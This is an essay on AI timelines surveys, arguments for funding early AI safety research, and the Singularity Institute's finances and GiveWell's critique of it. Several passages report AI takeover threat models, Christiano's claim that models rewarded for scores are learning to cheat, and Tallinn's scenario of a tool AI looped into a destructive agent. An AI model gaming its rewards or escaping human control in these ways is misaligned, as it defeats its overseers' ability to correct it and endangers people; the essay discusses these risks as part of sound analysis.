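| Survey | Answers | 10% chance of human-level AI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 296 | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 | 20% |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 | 17% |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 | 15% |

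The median forecast moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The pace of progress had evidently surprised researchers too. The answers also still depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 2047 date is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others in the same survey were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their median was 2116. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5%.

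In 2025 the AAAI published the results of another presidential panel, which had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. A respondent could think this and still expect the necessary new methods soon, since companies have been changing their methods while scaling them up.

Experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress as well as overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other subjects. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that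 AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the specialists. Underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't show that these extinction estimates are too low, but it is a reason not to prefer the superforecasters merely because they predicted elections well.

Some researchers still expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign both the buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI similarly slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm, and they think this gives people time to correct problems. Their argument is a good one for hospitals but applies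 less well to AI companies, which have strong reasons to use new models immediately in their own research, where an intelligence explosion would start.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training methods. It also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. The models' limited capability offers little reassurance about the future, since AI companies are working to increase it.

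A month later Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he reasoned that companies reward models for scoring well instead of for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to cheat. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover ever happening at 22%. His view is compatible with METR's, because METR assessed models that existed in July 2026 and he was talking about their successors. The two views aren't fully independent, since METR began as a team at a research centre that Christiano founded.

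Christiano's three years end in November 2029, a few weeks before the deadline for Kapor and Kurzweil's bet. He is far better informed than anyone the AI@50 organisers could have polled in 2006, because he can study working systems that show some of the behaviour he is worried about. But he didn't say what probability he meant by "high", so if what he fears hasn't happened by then, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was.

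## Arguments for and against funding work before the date is known

By the end of the 2000s, informed forecasts of human-level AI ranged from about 2020 to never. The Singularity Institute had stopped giving dates but still sought donations, so it needed a case for funding that didn't depend on a forecast. Bostrom had argued that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction was worth an enormous amount. Yudkowsky argued that the work had to start before anyone could see the danger coming.

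### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with what looks like an argument for haste. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year before people colonise space wastes resources that could have supported happy lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10^13 stars, and that advanced technology could get 10^42 ops of computing from each. A human brain needs at most about 10^17 ops, his own upper estimate from 1998. The number of simulated people who could live at the same time is therefore:

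10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each simulated person lives for a century, 10^38 lives are lost for every century of delay, or roughly 10^29 per second. For readers who doubted that simulated people were possible, he also assumed 10^10 ordinary humans around each star, which still gives more than 10^13 lives lost per second.

But delay loses little compared with extinction, which loses everything. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion, a 1% chance of extinction would lose 10 million years of that future on average. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides. Someone who finds the figure of 10^38 absurd can still accept the conclusion if they accept how long the future might last.

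Bostrom's figures also weaken Yudkowsky's 1999 argument for rushing to build superintelligence before nanotechnology. By those figures, waiting a few decades would lose almost nothing, so hurrying makes sense only if it reduces the total risk.

In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter (2007) took the paper as advice on philanthropy, which he thought should go primarily to preventing extinction. Human extinction would waste much less if other intelligent beings already occupied most of the universe, but he added that people may overestimate the chance that they do.

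A more serious problem is that the future may not be so long. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) found that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing the risk is large but not overwhelming. In the simplest such model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that people survive is worth v. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, so taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth 0.01 × v/r. If r is 10%, that comes to ten years. For the same reduction to be worth Bostrom's 10 million years, the risk in each later century has to fall to about one in ten million.

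Yudkowsky thought it could fall that far, but only with help from minds smarter than ours. He thought human institutions might survive another century but not another million years, and that smarter-than-human intelligence was both the way out and probably the most dangerous single risk. If he was right, AI deserved more attention than other dangers. But Bostrom's figure would then depend on a claim about what superintelligence would do for people, which he doesn't try to establish in his paper. He also gives no reason there to think that a donation in 2003 would have reduced the risk at all.

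### Why Yudkowsky wanted to start early

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted his argument as a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom was editing with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

Yudkowsky admitted that AI was the hardest of the book's dangers to discuss. Astronomers can use statistics to estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid strike, and physicists can use well-tested theories to rule out some disasters. Nobody could do either for AI, and Yudkowsky thought this made it more worrying. That goes a little too far, because ignorance is a good reason not to put the probability near zero but isn't a reason to put it high. People were also just as ignorant about whether any research would help.

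His better argument was that experts in Friendly AI would take years to train. The relevant knowledge was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other fields, and no university taught the combination. He cited a "ten-year rule", based on studies of music, mathematics and tennis, that nobody performs outstandingly without at least ten years of effort. Mozart started composing symphonies at 4 but needed another 13 years to write outstanding ones. So if the world was going to need these experts urgently, they had to start studying full-time years earlier.

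He also argued that engineers couldn't invent safety at the last moment and add it to a finished design. AI techniques improve through decades of small adjustments, and the people making those adjustments to neural networks had not been thinking about long-term safety. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits and companies later spent a fortune fixing the results. He feared ending up with powerful, mature techniques that nobody could make safe without redoing thirty years of work.

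Even so, he asked for relatively little money. He wrote that if the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to sound relevant, producing "a mess of false solutions". He wanted multi-year grants for young scientists who were already interested, which would take considerably more than the existing funding but much less than a Manhattan Project. A few years earlier, he had thought he could use $100 million every year.

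The ten-year rule probably overstates the time needed. Many researchers who moved into AI safety from machine learning or physics in the 2010s and 2020s did useful work within a couple of years, partly because a few people had already spent a decade working out what the problems were. This somewhat supports having funded those few.

### What a ten-year head start is worth

The case for starting early can be written as a formula. Let p(t) be the probability that superintelligence arrives t years from now, and R(n) the amount by which n years of safety work would lower the chance of catastrophe. R is zero if the work hasn't started. The value of starting now instead of in ten years is:

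V = Σ p(t) × [R(t) − R(t − 10)]

For each possible date, this calculation multiplies the chance of arrival by the extra safety gained by starting earlier, then adds the results.

In an example with invented numbers, a donor in 2000 thinks there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, spread evenly at 0.5% a year, and expects the yearly chance to stay the same for some time afterwards. The work has a lead time of 15 years, meaning it does no good until it has run that long. After that, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

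A programme that starts in 2000 is ready in 2015, and one that starts in 2010 is ready in 2025. If superintelligence arrives before 2015, both are too late, and if it arrives after 2025, both are in time. The head start therefore matters only in the ten years between, which have a 5% chance of including the arrival. Its value is 5% of one percentage point, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. (If the work instead helps a little more each year until year 15, the total is the same, but more of it comes from earlier dates.)

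About 6 billion people were alive in 2000, so a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving all of them is equivalent to saving 3 million lives on average. If the extra ten years of work cost $100 million, that is about $33 per life, without counting future generations. Yet this donor thinks there is an 87.5% chance that superintelligence is more than 25 years away or will never come.

She can be much more pessimistic about the research and still want to fund it. GiveWell's top charities now need very roughly $5,000 to save a life. To match that, the programme needs only a 1 in 15,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe if superintelligence arrives in those ten years, though nobody in 2000 could tell a chance that small from zero.

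Changing the dates can reverse the result.

| Belief in 2000 about arrival | Lead time | When the head start helps | Chance of arrival then | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year from 2000 | 15 years | 2015 to 2025 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Certain by 2010 | 15 years | 2015 to 2025 | 0% | 0 |
| Impossible before 2050, then 0.5% a year | 15 years | 2015 to 2025 | 0% | 0 |
| Impossible before 2050, then 0.5% a year | 50 years | 2050 to 2060 | 5% | 0.05 |

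An earlier date can eliminate the case for funding, as the second row shows, although people usually assume it strengthens the case. Somebody who was sure of superintelligence by 2010 had no reason to fund research that would take until 2015. The Singularity Institute was close to this position in October 2000, when it thought 2008 or 2010 was the most likely date. Yudkowsky's later argument about training people for ten years makes sense only if superintelligence is expected later than that.

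The last row shows that someone who thinks AI is very distant can still favour early work if they also think the problem is very hard. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a 2019 post on the discussion site LessWrong, takes roughly this view. It says that safe AI might require answers to philosophical questions that could take a century, and that starting only after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless.

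No superintelligence arrived between 2015 and 2025, so the head start in the first row would have made no difference. That doesn't show the donor was wrong to fund it, since she thought there was a 95% chance that none would arrive. If the true lead time is 25 years, the decade that matters runs from 2025 to 2035.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes can justify almost anything. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for extremely large numbers, and even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. The threat is very unlikely to be real, but adding a few symbols to it increases the number of victims far more than it reduces the threat's credibility. Anyone who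 simply multiplies the probability by the number of victims should therefore pay. Yudkowsky didn't think people should, and he worried about an AI that would, but he had no satisfactory solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger first offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal puts the chance of getting back 100 livres at perhaps 1 in 1,000 and the chance of getting back 20,000 much lower, so a bigger promise doesn't help the mugger.

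The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger only has to make a large enough promise. He offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 happy days minus that one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake, arguably, was to name a probability before hearing the size of the promise, which he had sensibly refused to do when the offer was money.

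A fundraiser could use Bostrom's figure of 10^38 lives in the same way. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if people's actions have "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual colonisation, this effect outweighs their effect on its timing. A donor who applies that reasoning to every charity never needs to ask whether the research works. Karnofsky later raised this objection against the Singularity Institute.

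One reply is that the danger isn't improbable. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky agreed that people who plan their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff are almost certain to fail, but he added that they have sometimes underestimated the chance. In his example, the physicist Leo Szilard was trying in 1939 to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions, which Fermi called a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if people may die of it.

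This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but a donor needs to know how likely a donation is to change the outcome. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the difference with a story in which God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that the stranger can change the result is tiny.

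In the example from 2000, $100 million buys a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so a gift of $1,000 buys a chance of about 1 in 200 million. Any large project gives similarly small odds when its chance of success is divided among its contributors. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment headed *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. Giving would be a Pascal's wager only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success.

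Voting is the usual comparison. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* cites estimates that one vote has a 1/n to 10/n chance of deciding an election with n voters. With ten million voters, that is at best one in a million, yet people don't think it irrational to vote for the good of the country. Wiblin (2012) used the same comparison in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* to defend spending one's life on making AI safe.

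The comparison with voting shows that a small probability alone does not make something a Pascal's mugging. But people can estimate the chance of deciding an election because there have been thousands of elections, some of them very close. There was no record of safety research preventing a catastrophe, so a donor in the 2000s could only guess at the whole programme's chance of success. The smaller the guess, the harder it was to distinguish from the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise.

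*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes this harder to avoid. Its mugger claims no magic powers. He asks for a free pint in a pub by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. If vast stakes were enough to justify a donation, they would also justify buying him the drink. The donor still needs evidence that one use of the money is more likely to help than another.

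### Theory before the technology exists

Early research may have had almost no chance of success because nobody knew what kind of AI to make safe. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously, but he thought somebody who had studied widely enough could make progress, and he asked critics how long they had studied before deciding that nobody could. He also pointed out that being unable to solve a problem doesn't make it go away. These replies are fair, but they don't show that money would have produced progress.

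His own chapter is mixed evidence. He said early researchers who thought a neural network trained by backpropagation would be intelligent were like alchemists, but companies now build their most capable AI systems from such networks. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goal. Theory about such a program is of limited use for a language model, which has no explicit goal written into it.

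But he described the danger better than he described the machine. He wrote that researchers could cause a catastrophe by accumulating methods that worked, without deeply understanding how the combined system worked, and wrongly believing it to be friendly. He also complained that neural networks were opaque and hard to make transparent. Both remarks still mostly apply today, when METR has more confidence in the limits of Anthropic's models than in the company's safeguards.

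So theorists could identify some of the problems in 2006, but most of the practical methods depended on later advances in AI. Christiano and his colleagues published their method of training AI from human feedback in 2017, once neural networks could learn complicated behaviour from such feedback. A larger budget in 2000 could hardly have produced the method much sooner, because the networks weren't yet capable enough. This lowers R in the formula for early years of work, though not to zero if some of those years are spent identifying problems.

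### Saving the money for later

The calculation for the donor in 2000 compared ten extra years of safety work with saving lives in some other way. But she could also invest the $100 million and spend it on AI safety in 2010. If she is sure that superintelligence will arrive eventually, there is a 92.5% chance that it arrives late enough for work started in 2000 to help, and an 87.5% chance for work started in 2010, so waiting is better if it makes the money about 6% more effective. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that it ever arrives, those chances fall to 42.5% and 37.5%, and waiting has to make the money 13% more effective. At a real return of 3% a year, she would have 34% more to spend in 2010, so waiting is better in both cases. Spending at once is better only if she puts the chance that superintelligence ever arrives below about 27%, because the years from 2015 to 2025 then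 account for a much larger share of the danger that the work could reduce.

Later donors also know more. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, also from 2014, Ord called the earlier lack of knowledge nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find out that another danger mattered more, that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

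He didn't conclude that people should do nothing. Some kinds of work are worth more when they come early:

- Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, because people waste less effort going the wrong way.
- Training pays off over more years if it comes at the start of a career.
- Recruiting brings in people who recruit others. Ord thought an early hour spent on this could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
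- Some research has to happen in sequence, as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

He was least sure about the last of these, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on recruitment, training and choosing a direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was credible or persuade other academics to take it seriously.

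This is the best argument for the small grants Yudkowsky wanted, because they would have paid for training and a few serious papers. It is a much weaker argument for a large research programme in 2000. But Ord's schedule also depended on a forecast. He used a survey in which the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, and so expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. If Christiano is right about the three years to November 2029, people who followed the schedule strictly would have begun most of their direct research only about five years before the danger.

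Hanson (2017) went further than Ord, arguing in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that society as a whole had little reason to work on the problem yet unless one small project might suddenly become more powerful than everyone else. Otherwise, he expected AI systems to be like companies and cities, which are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, but have not destroyed the world. Owners who lose control of them lose money, and law, competition, social norms and politics restrain them from outside. He saw no reason why these restraints should stop working, and since people understood so little about future AI, he thought they should mostly wait.

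The comparison is useful, but companies consist of people, who need food and clean air and can refuse orders. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives several ways things could go wrong without a sudden takeover. Property rights might not protect people from far more capable machines. Making an AI safe might make it slower and more expensive, so that unsafe ones win the market. And a very persuasive AI might change what people want without taking anything from them by force.

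In the comments on the post, Hanson replied that solving a problem takes a certain amount of resources, not time, so people could save now and make a big effort when they saw signs of trouble. Other participants doubted that money could replace time. One wrote that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a hundred people working for two years achieve only a fifth as much as ten people working for twenty, with the same total labour. The same participant added that this might not apply if the problem needs a single breakthrough, because separate teams can all look for it at once.

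The post also pointed out that a donor who saves money for an emergency will be competing with everyone else who notices the emergency. The extra money may then achieve little because there are too few qualified researchers. This is a strong reply to the calculation about investing the $100 million, which assumed that a dollar in 2010 would buy as much safety as a dollar in 2000. When a subject has almost no funding, the first few grants may be worth far more than the same sum added later to a large budget.

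Hanson allowed that a few people should keep watch and warn everyone else if the danger came closer, but he wrote that general AI wasn't "remotely close". He offered to bet against Christiano's estimates of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. AI hasn't made human labour obsolete, and about three of the ten years remain. But AI models now outperform human experts at designing some AI experiments, so it would be hard to say today that general AI isn't remotely close. Hanson (2022) was still asking *Why not wait on AI risk?* in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

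In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said he expected concrete signs of a problem to appear before it was too late. Signs have since appeared, along with a lot of funding. Nobody yet knows whether the signs and the funding came early enough, because the lead time is still unknown.

### People who are suffering now

A donor in 2003 could instead give the money to people dying of malaria or hunger. Those people certainly existed, and there were proven ways to help them. Many people think the living have a stronger claim to help than people who may never be born, however many there might be.

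In his 2003 paper, Bostrom considered the view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts their lives short. He put the loss at about 40 years for each of 6 billion people, or 240 billion years of life. This would be a disaster, but he placed it in the same general range as the continuing harms of poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would therefore be very important but wouldn't automatically take priority, and donors should look at where they can do the most good.

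That is much weaker than his conclusion for standard utilitarians, which was that they should make existential risk their first four priorities. But it doesn't defeat the case for early funding, because the estimate of $33 per life counted only people who were alive in 2000. Someone who cares only about those people can still accept the case. Their reason for rejecting it would be doubt that the research would work, or a belief that people should help those in certain need before preventing an uncertain disaster.

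Concern for living people also revives the argument for speed. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that new technology would let some of them live long enough to benefit from the colonisation of space, but only if it came before they died. About 55 million people a year were dying in 2003, a little under 1% of the population. Someone who cares only about the living, and is confident that a safe superintelligence would end most of those deaths, should therefore accept a delay of only a little over a year to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, while Bostrom's standard utilitarian would accept 10 million years.

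## The Singularity Institute and its donors, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute used these arguments to raise money for more than a decade. It left an unusually full record of how it spent the money, what its staff told a sceptic who questioned them, and why that sceptic advised people not to give.

### From building AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its early funding. According to Timelines Wiki, it began accepting public donations in April 2001, after receiving tax-exempt status. That July it started work on Flare, the programming language from Yudkowsky's original plan, but cancelled the project in 2003.

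The institute's concern with safety grew in stages. In June 2001 it published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's long document on how to design an AI that would stay friendly while it improved itself. In 2004 the new executive director, Tyler Emerson, told supporters in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, that the aim was still to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, but that the institute would not begin any project that might endanger humanity until somebody had proven that the result would be good for everyone (Emerson 2004). He also reported that the design was nearly complete, that the theory of Friendliness needed much more work, and that the development team had two confirmed members.

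The same bulletin still treated speed as desirable. It advised people to accelerate AI if they wanted the singularity sooner, and to work on Friendly AI if they wanted it to go well.

The institute had made safety a condition of building AI by May 2004, but its tax forms changed later. Until 2006 they gave its purpose as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI. In 2007 this became developing AI that was "safe, stable, and self-modifying". The 2010 version put theory first, added support for a community of researchers, and for the first time mentioned improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The institute never entirely gave up the idea of building the AI itself, which its 2013 mission statement still allowed "as necessary".

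### What donors paid for

The institute hoped to decide the future of humanity, but the sums involved were small. Yudkowsky had once imagined what he could do with $100 million a year. In 2004 the institute was looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, and one supporter had pledged $2,000. All of the money was for what Emerson called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

| Period | Item | Amount |
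|---|---|---|
| March and April 2004 | Donations, if the monthly donors paid both times | about $9,200 |
| 2004 | Matching fund sought for Yudkowsky's salary | $10,000 |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Gifts matched in a campaign led by Peter Thiel | up to $100,000 |
| 2009 | Gross receipts | $631,794 |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Gifts matched by Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | up to $125,000 |
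| Year to February 2011 | Income | $500,000 to $700,000 |
| Year to February 2011 | Part of that income given by Thiel | $250,000 |
| 2011 | Spending per year | about $500,000 |

A few people gave most of this money. Evans gave $7,000 of the $9,200 in the spring of 2004, and was still matching other people's donations almost seven years later. Thiel, an investor and co-founder of the payment company PayPal, provided between a third and a half of the institute's income in the year to February 2011. Because it depended so heavily on one donor, the institute didn't need to persuade many people that its arguments were right.

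### The interview of February 2011

GiveWell recommended charities with measurable results, mostly in poor countries, but its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) acknowledged that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. It still did not consider donating to the institute a strong opportunity to do good.

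In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's programme for visiting fellows, and several colleagues. His notes list four full-time salaries totalling $226,000, the lowest $36,000 and the highest Yudkowsky's $80,000. The fellows cost about $15,000 a month. Some of the work was theoretical, such as asking how a program could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. Much of it was less obviously about AI. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books, and the institute's president, Michael Vassar, wanted to assemble experts to sort out the research on subjects such as nutrition.

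Karnofsky asked whether the institute could do substantially more with substantially more money. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They liked to keep a small surplus in case they met somebody they wanted to hire, and they were thinking about better premises. They said a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the theory and the right team.

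This answer makes the funding claim harder to defend. Somebody could have accepted that superintelligence was near and dangerous, and that the work had to start early, and still had nothing specific to fund. Yudkowsky had argued in 2006 that experts take many years to train, which suggests spending on students and young researchers. The fellows programme did some of this, but the staff did not offer to expand it.

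Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute's staff that he accepted much of their case, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity. But he couldn't tell whether they were the right team, and he wanted to see achievements that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as patents or successful products. He thought that if they had special insight into AI, they should be able to sell a better program for speech recognition or translation. They replied that publishing useful knowledge about AI might help somebody else build an unsafe one first. This was a reasonable worry, but withholding the knowledge left outsiders with no way to check whether the insight existed.

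Some supporters had told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success made the institute the best charity in the world. He rejected this argument as Pascal's mugging, and the institute's staff said they rejected it too.

### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

During the interview the staff had named Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype, as one of their most impressive supporters. He had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none and become a donor. Karnofsky thought that talking to Tallinn might change his own mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a transcript of their 10 May phone call and the emails that followed until late June.

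Tallinn put the chance that people would die in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compared himself to a terminally ill patient, who will try a treatment even if this isn't the ideal time to develop it. Karnofsky said developing safety tools so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet, or perhaps even the computer, existed. Tallinn wanted the institute to use money to expand its search for answers, but he too thought it had enough for its current work.

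Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they expected, and that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He also suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system was, six years before Google researchers published the transformer.

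Most of the emails were about a design that Karnofsky called the Google Maps AGI. For each action a person might take, the program would predict the outcome and score it by how well it matched what the person asked for. It would then report the best action without carrying it out, in much the same way that Google Maps works out a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that developers who built AI like this wouldn't need a theory of Friendliness.

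Tallinn answered that such a program is one small step away from a dangerous one. Somebody only has to write a simple loop that queries the program for an action, carries it out, and repeats. In his example, the loop queries the program for messages to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Competing teams would also want to avoid the delay of having a person read their program's advice. Karnofsky expected developers to keep people in charge until they were very confident that it was safe to do otherwise.

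He also doubted that a program could acquire general intelligence by trial and error, since it would need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. Even in chess, he pointed out, people had written the winning algorithms, and no program had taught itself from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone and beat one of the strongest human-written chess programs. Language models didn't need a simulated world because they learned from what people had written about the world.

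Karnofsky and Tallinn hardly disagreed about dates. When Karnofsky called AGI "very very far in the future", Tallinn asked for a number and gave his own estimate, a chance of at least 10% that it would arrive within two decades, by 2031. Karnofsky answered that this "doesn't sound unreasonable" and wasn't a key point of disagreement. By "far" he had meant that people would build many powerful but narrower AIs first, even if AGI arrived within twenty years. He thought one of those, perhaps a program that was superhuman only at philosophy, could then quickly redo all the institute's work.

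This is a better objection to early research than saying that AI is far off, because it still applies if AI comes soon. His prediction has partly come true. AI models already help with safety research, although they are general systems and not the specialised ones he imagined. But people still have to know what to ask them and how to recognise a wrong answer.

### The review of May 2012

A year later Karnofsky published a long review of the institute on LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky had started. GiveWell endorsed his conclusion that it should not recommend the institute, but he presented the arguments as his personal views. He had three main objections.

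His most surprising claim was that an AI built to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had designed a superintelligence, written what it believed was an airtight safety proof, had a hundred brilliant people check it, and then switched the machine on. He thought the chance of disaster would be above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, or it might correctly prove the wrong thing. Cryptographers had often made both kinds of error in security proofs, even after decades of practice. The machine might also have the right goal but a false picture of the world. Complex plans usually fail if nobody can test and correct them along the way, and this plan allowed no second attempt.

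He also complained that the institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries the action out. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought it natural to expect the same of AGI. A tool could even help people develop a safe agent, by letting them test its goals before giving it any power. He argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents.

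Finally, Karnofsky thought the institute's scenario depended on too many things happening together. He argued that its theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before weaker AI had changed the world or improved people's understanding of the problem. He put the chance at over 90% that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Tallinn had made the same complaint about Karnofsky's own scenario, which was also very specific. It needed AGI to take the form of a tool, have no side effects, and never help anybody create an agent.

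If the theory had less than a 10% chance of mattering, and an AI built on it had less than a 10% chance of turning out well, the chance of both was below 1%. That would still be enough for the donor in the earlier example, who needed only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. But Karnofsky also thought that the work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the risk. If an organisation is more likely to do harm than good, high stakes are a reason not to fund it.

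### Imminence as a lesser objection

Karnofsky listed the timing of AGI separately, among "other objections". He wrote that it wasn't clear whether AGI was "imminent enough to be relevant" or whether other risks were closer. He also questioned whether AGI would be as powerful as the institute believed, and whether a powerful AI would attack people instead of bargaining with them.

He then wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong, and its scenario likely enough to be worth investing in. He summarised the institute as expecting AGI, with some probability, within 20 to 100 years. That was near enough for him, so the best-known critic of the funding claim did not reject it over timing. His doubts about the staff would have remained, but they concerned who should get the money.

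### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky judged the institute's staff more closely than he would have judged the staff of a malaria-net charity, because there were no past results from this kind of work to rely on. The institute had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his main objections, and few experts endorsed it. Thiel and Kurzweil had both supported it, but he got the impression from their talks that neither agreed with its specific views.

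He also thought the staff believed they were unusually rational without having the achievements to show for it. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but pointed out that writing well about basketball doesn't make someone a good player. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, books and rationality training, and little on AI.

In 2009 the institute lost $118,803, or 22% of its $541,080 budget, to embezzlement by a former contractor. An intern discovered the theft, and the institute later recovered some of the money through the courts. Karnofsky thought a loss of this size pointed to a major failure in hiring or financial controls.

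He advised people not to donate, although he thought the case for giving the institute some money was stronger than the case for funding it at its current level. He said donors who cared about human extinction could put their money in a fund reserved for that cause and wait for a better organisation. He argued that this would do more for the institute's mission than donating, because it would give the staff a reason to improve.

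### The replies of Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky

Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, read a draft before Karnofsky published it. He agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. Several people now checked the bank accounts regularly, and many of his other improvements came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been unable to run the organisation and had known it. Others had tried and failed, and he thought the institute had survived until it found Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving.

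Muehlhauser was less willing to concede the main argument, and denied that the institute's case depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He argued that the world needed specialists who could work out from the mathematics of a proposed AI how it would affect the things people care about. Part of their job would be to judge which research would still be useful later. This makes the mission easier to defend but harder to evaluate. Karnofsky replied that the broader an organisation's aims are, the more impressive its staff have to be, because donors have fewer specific results to check.

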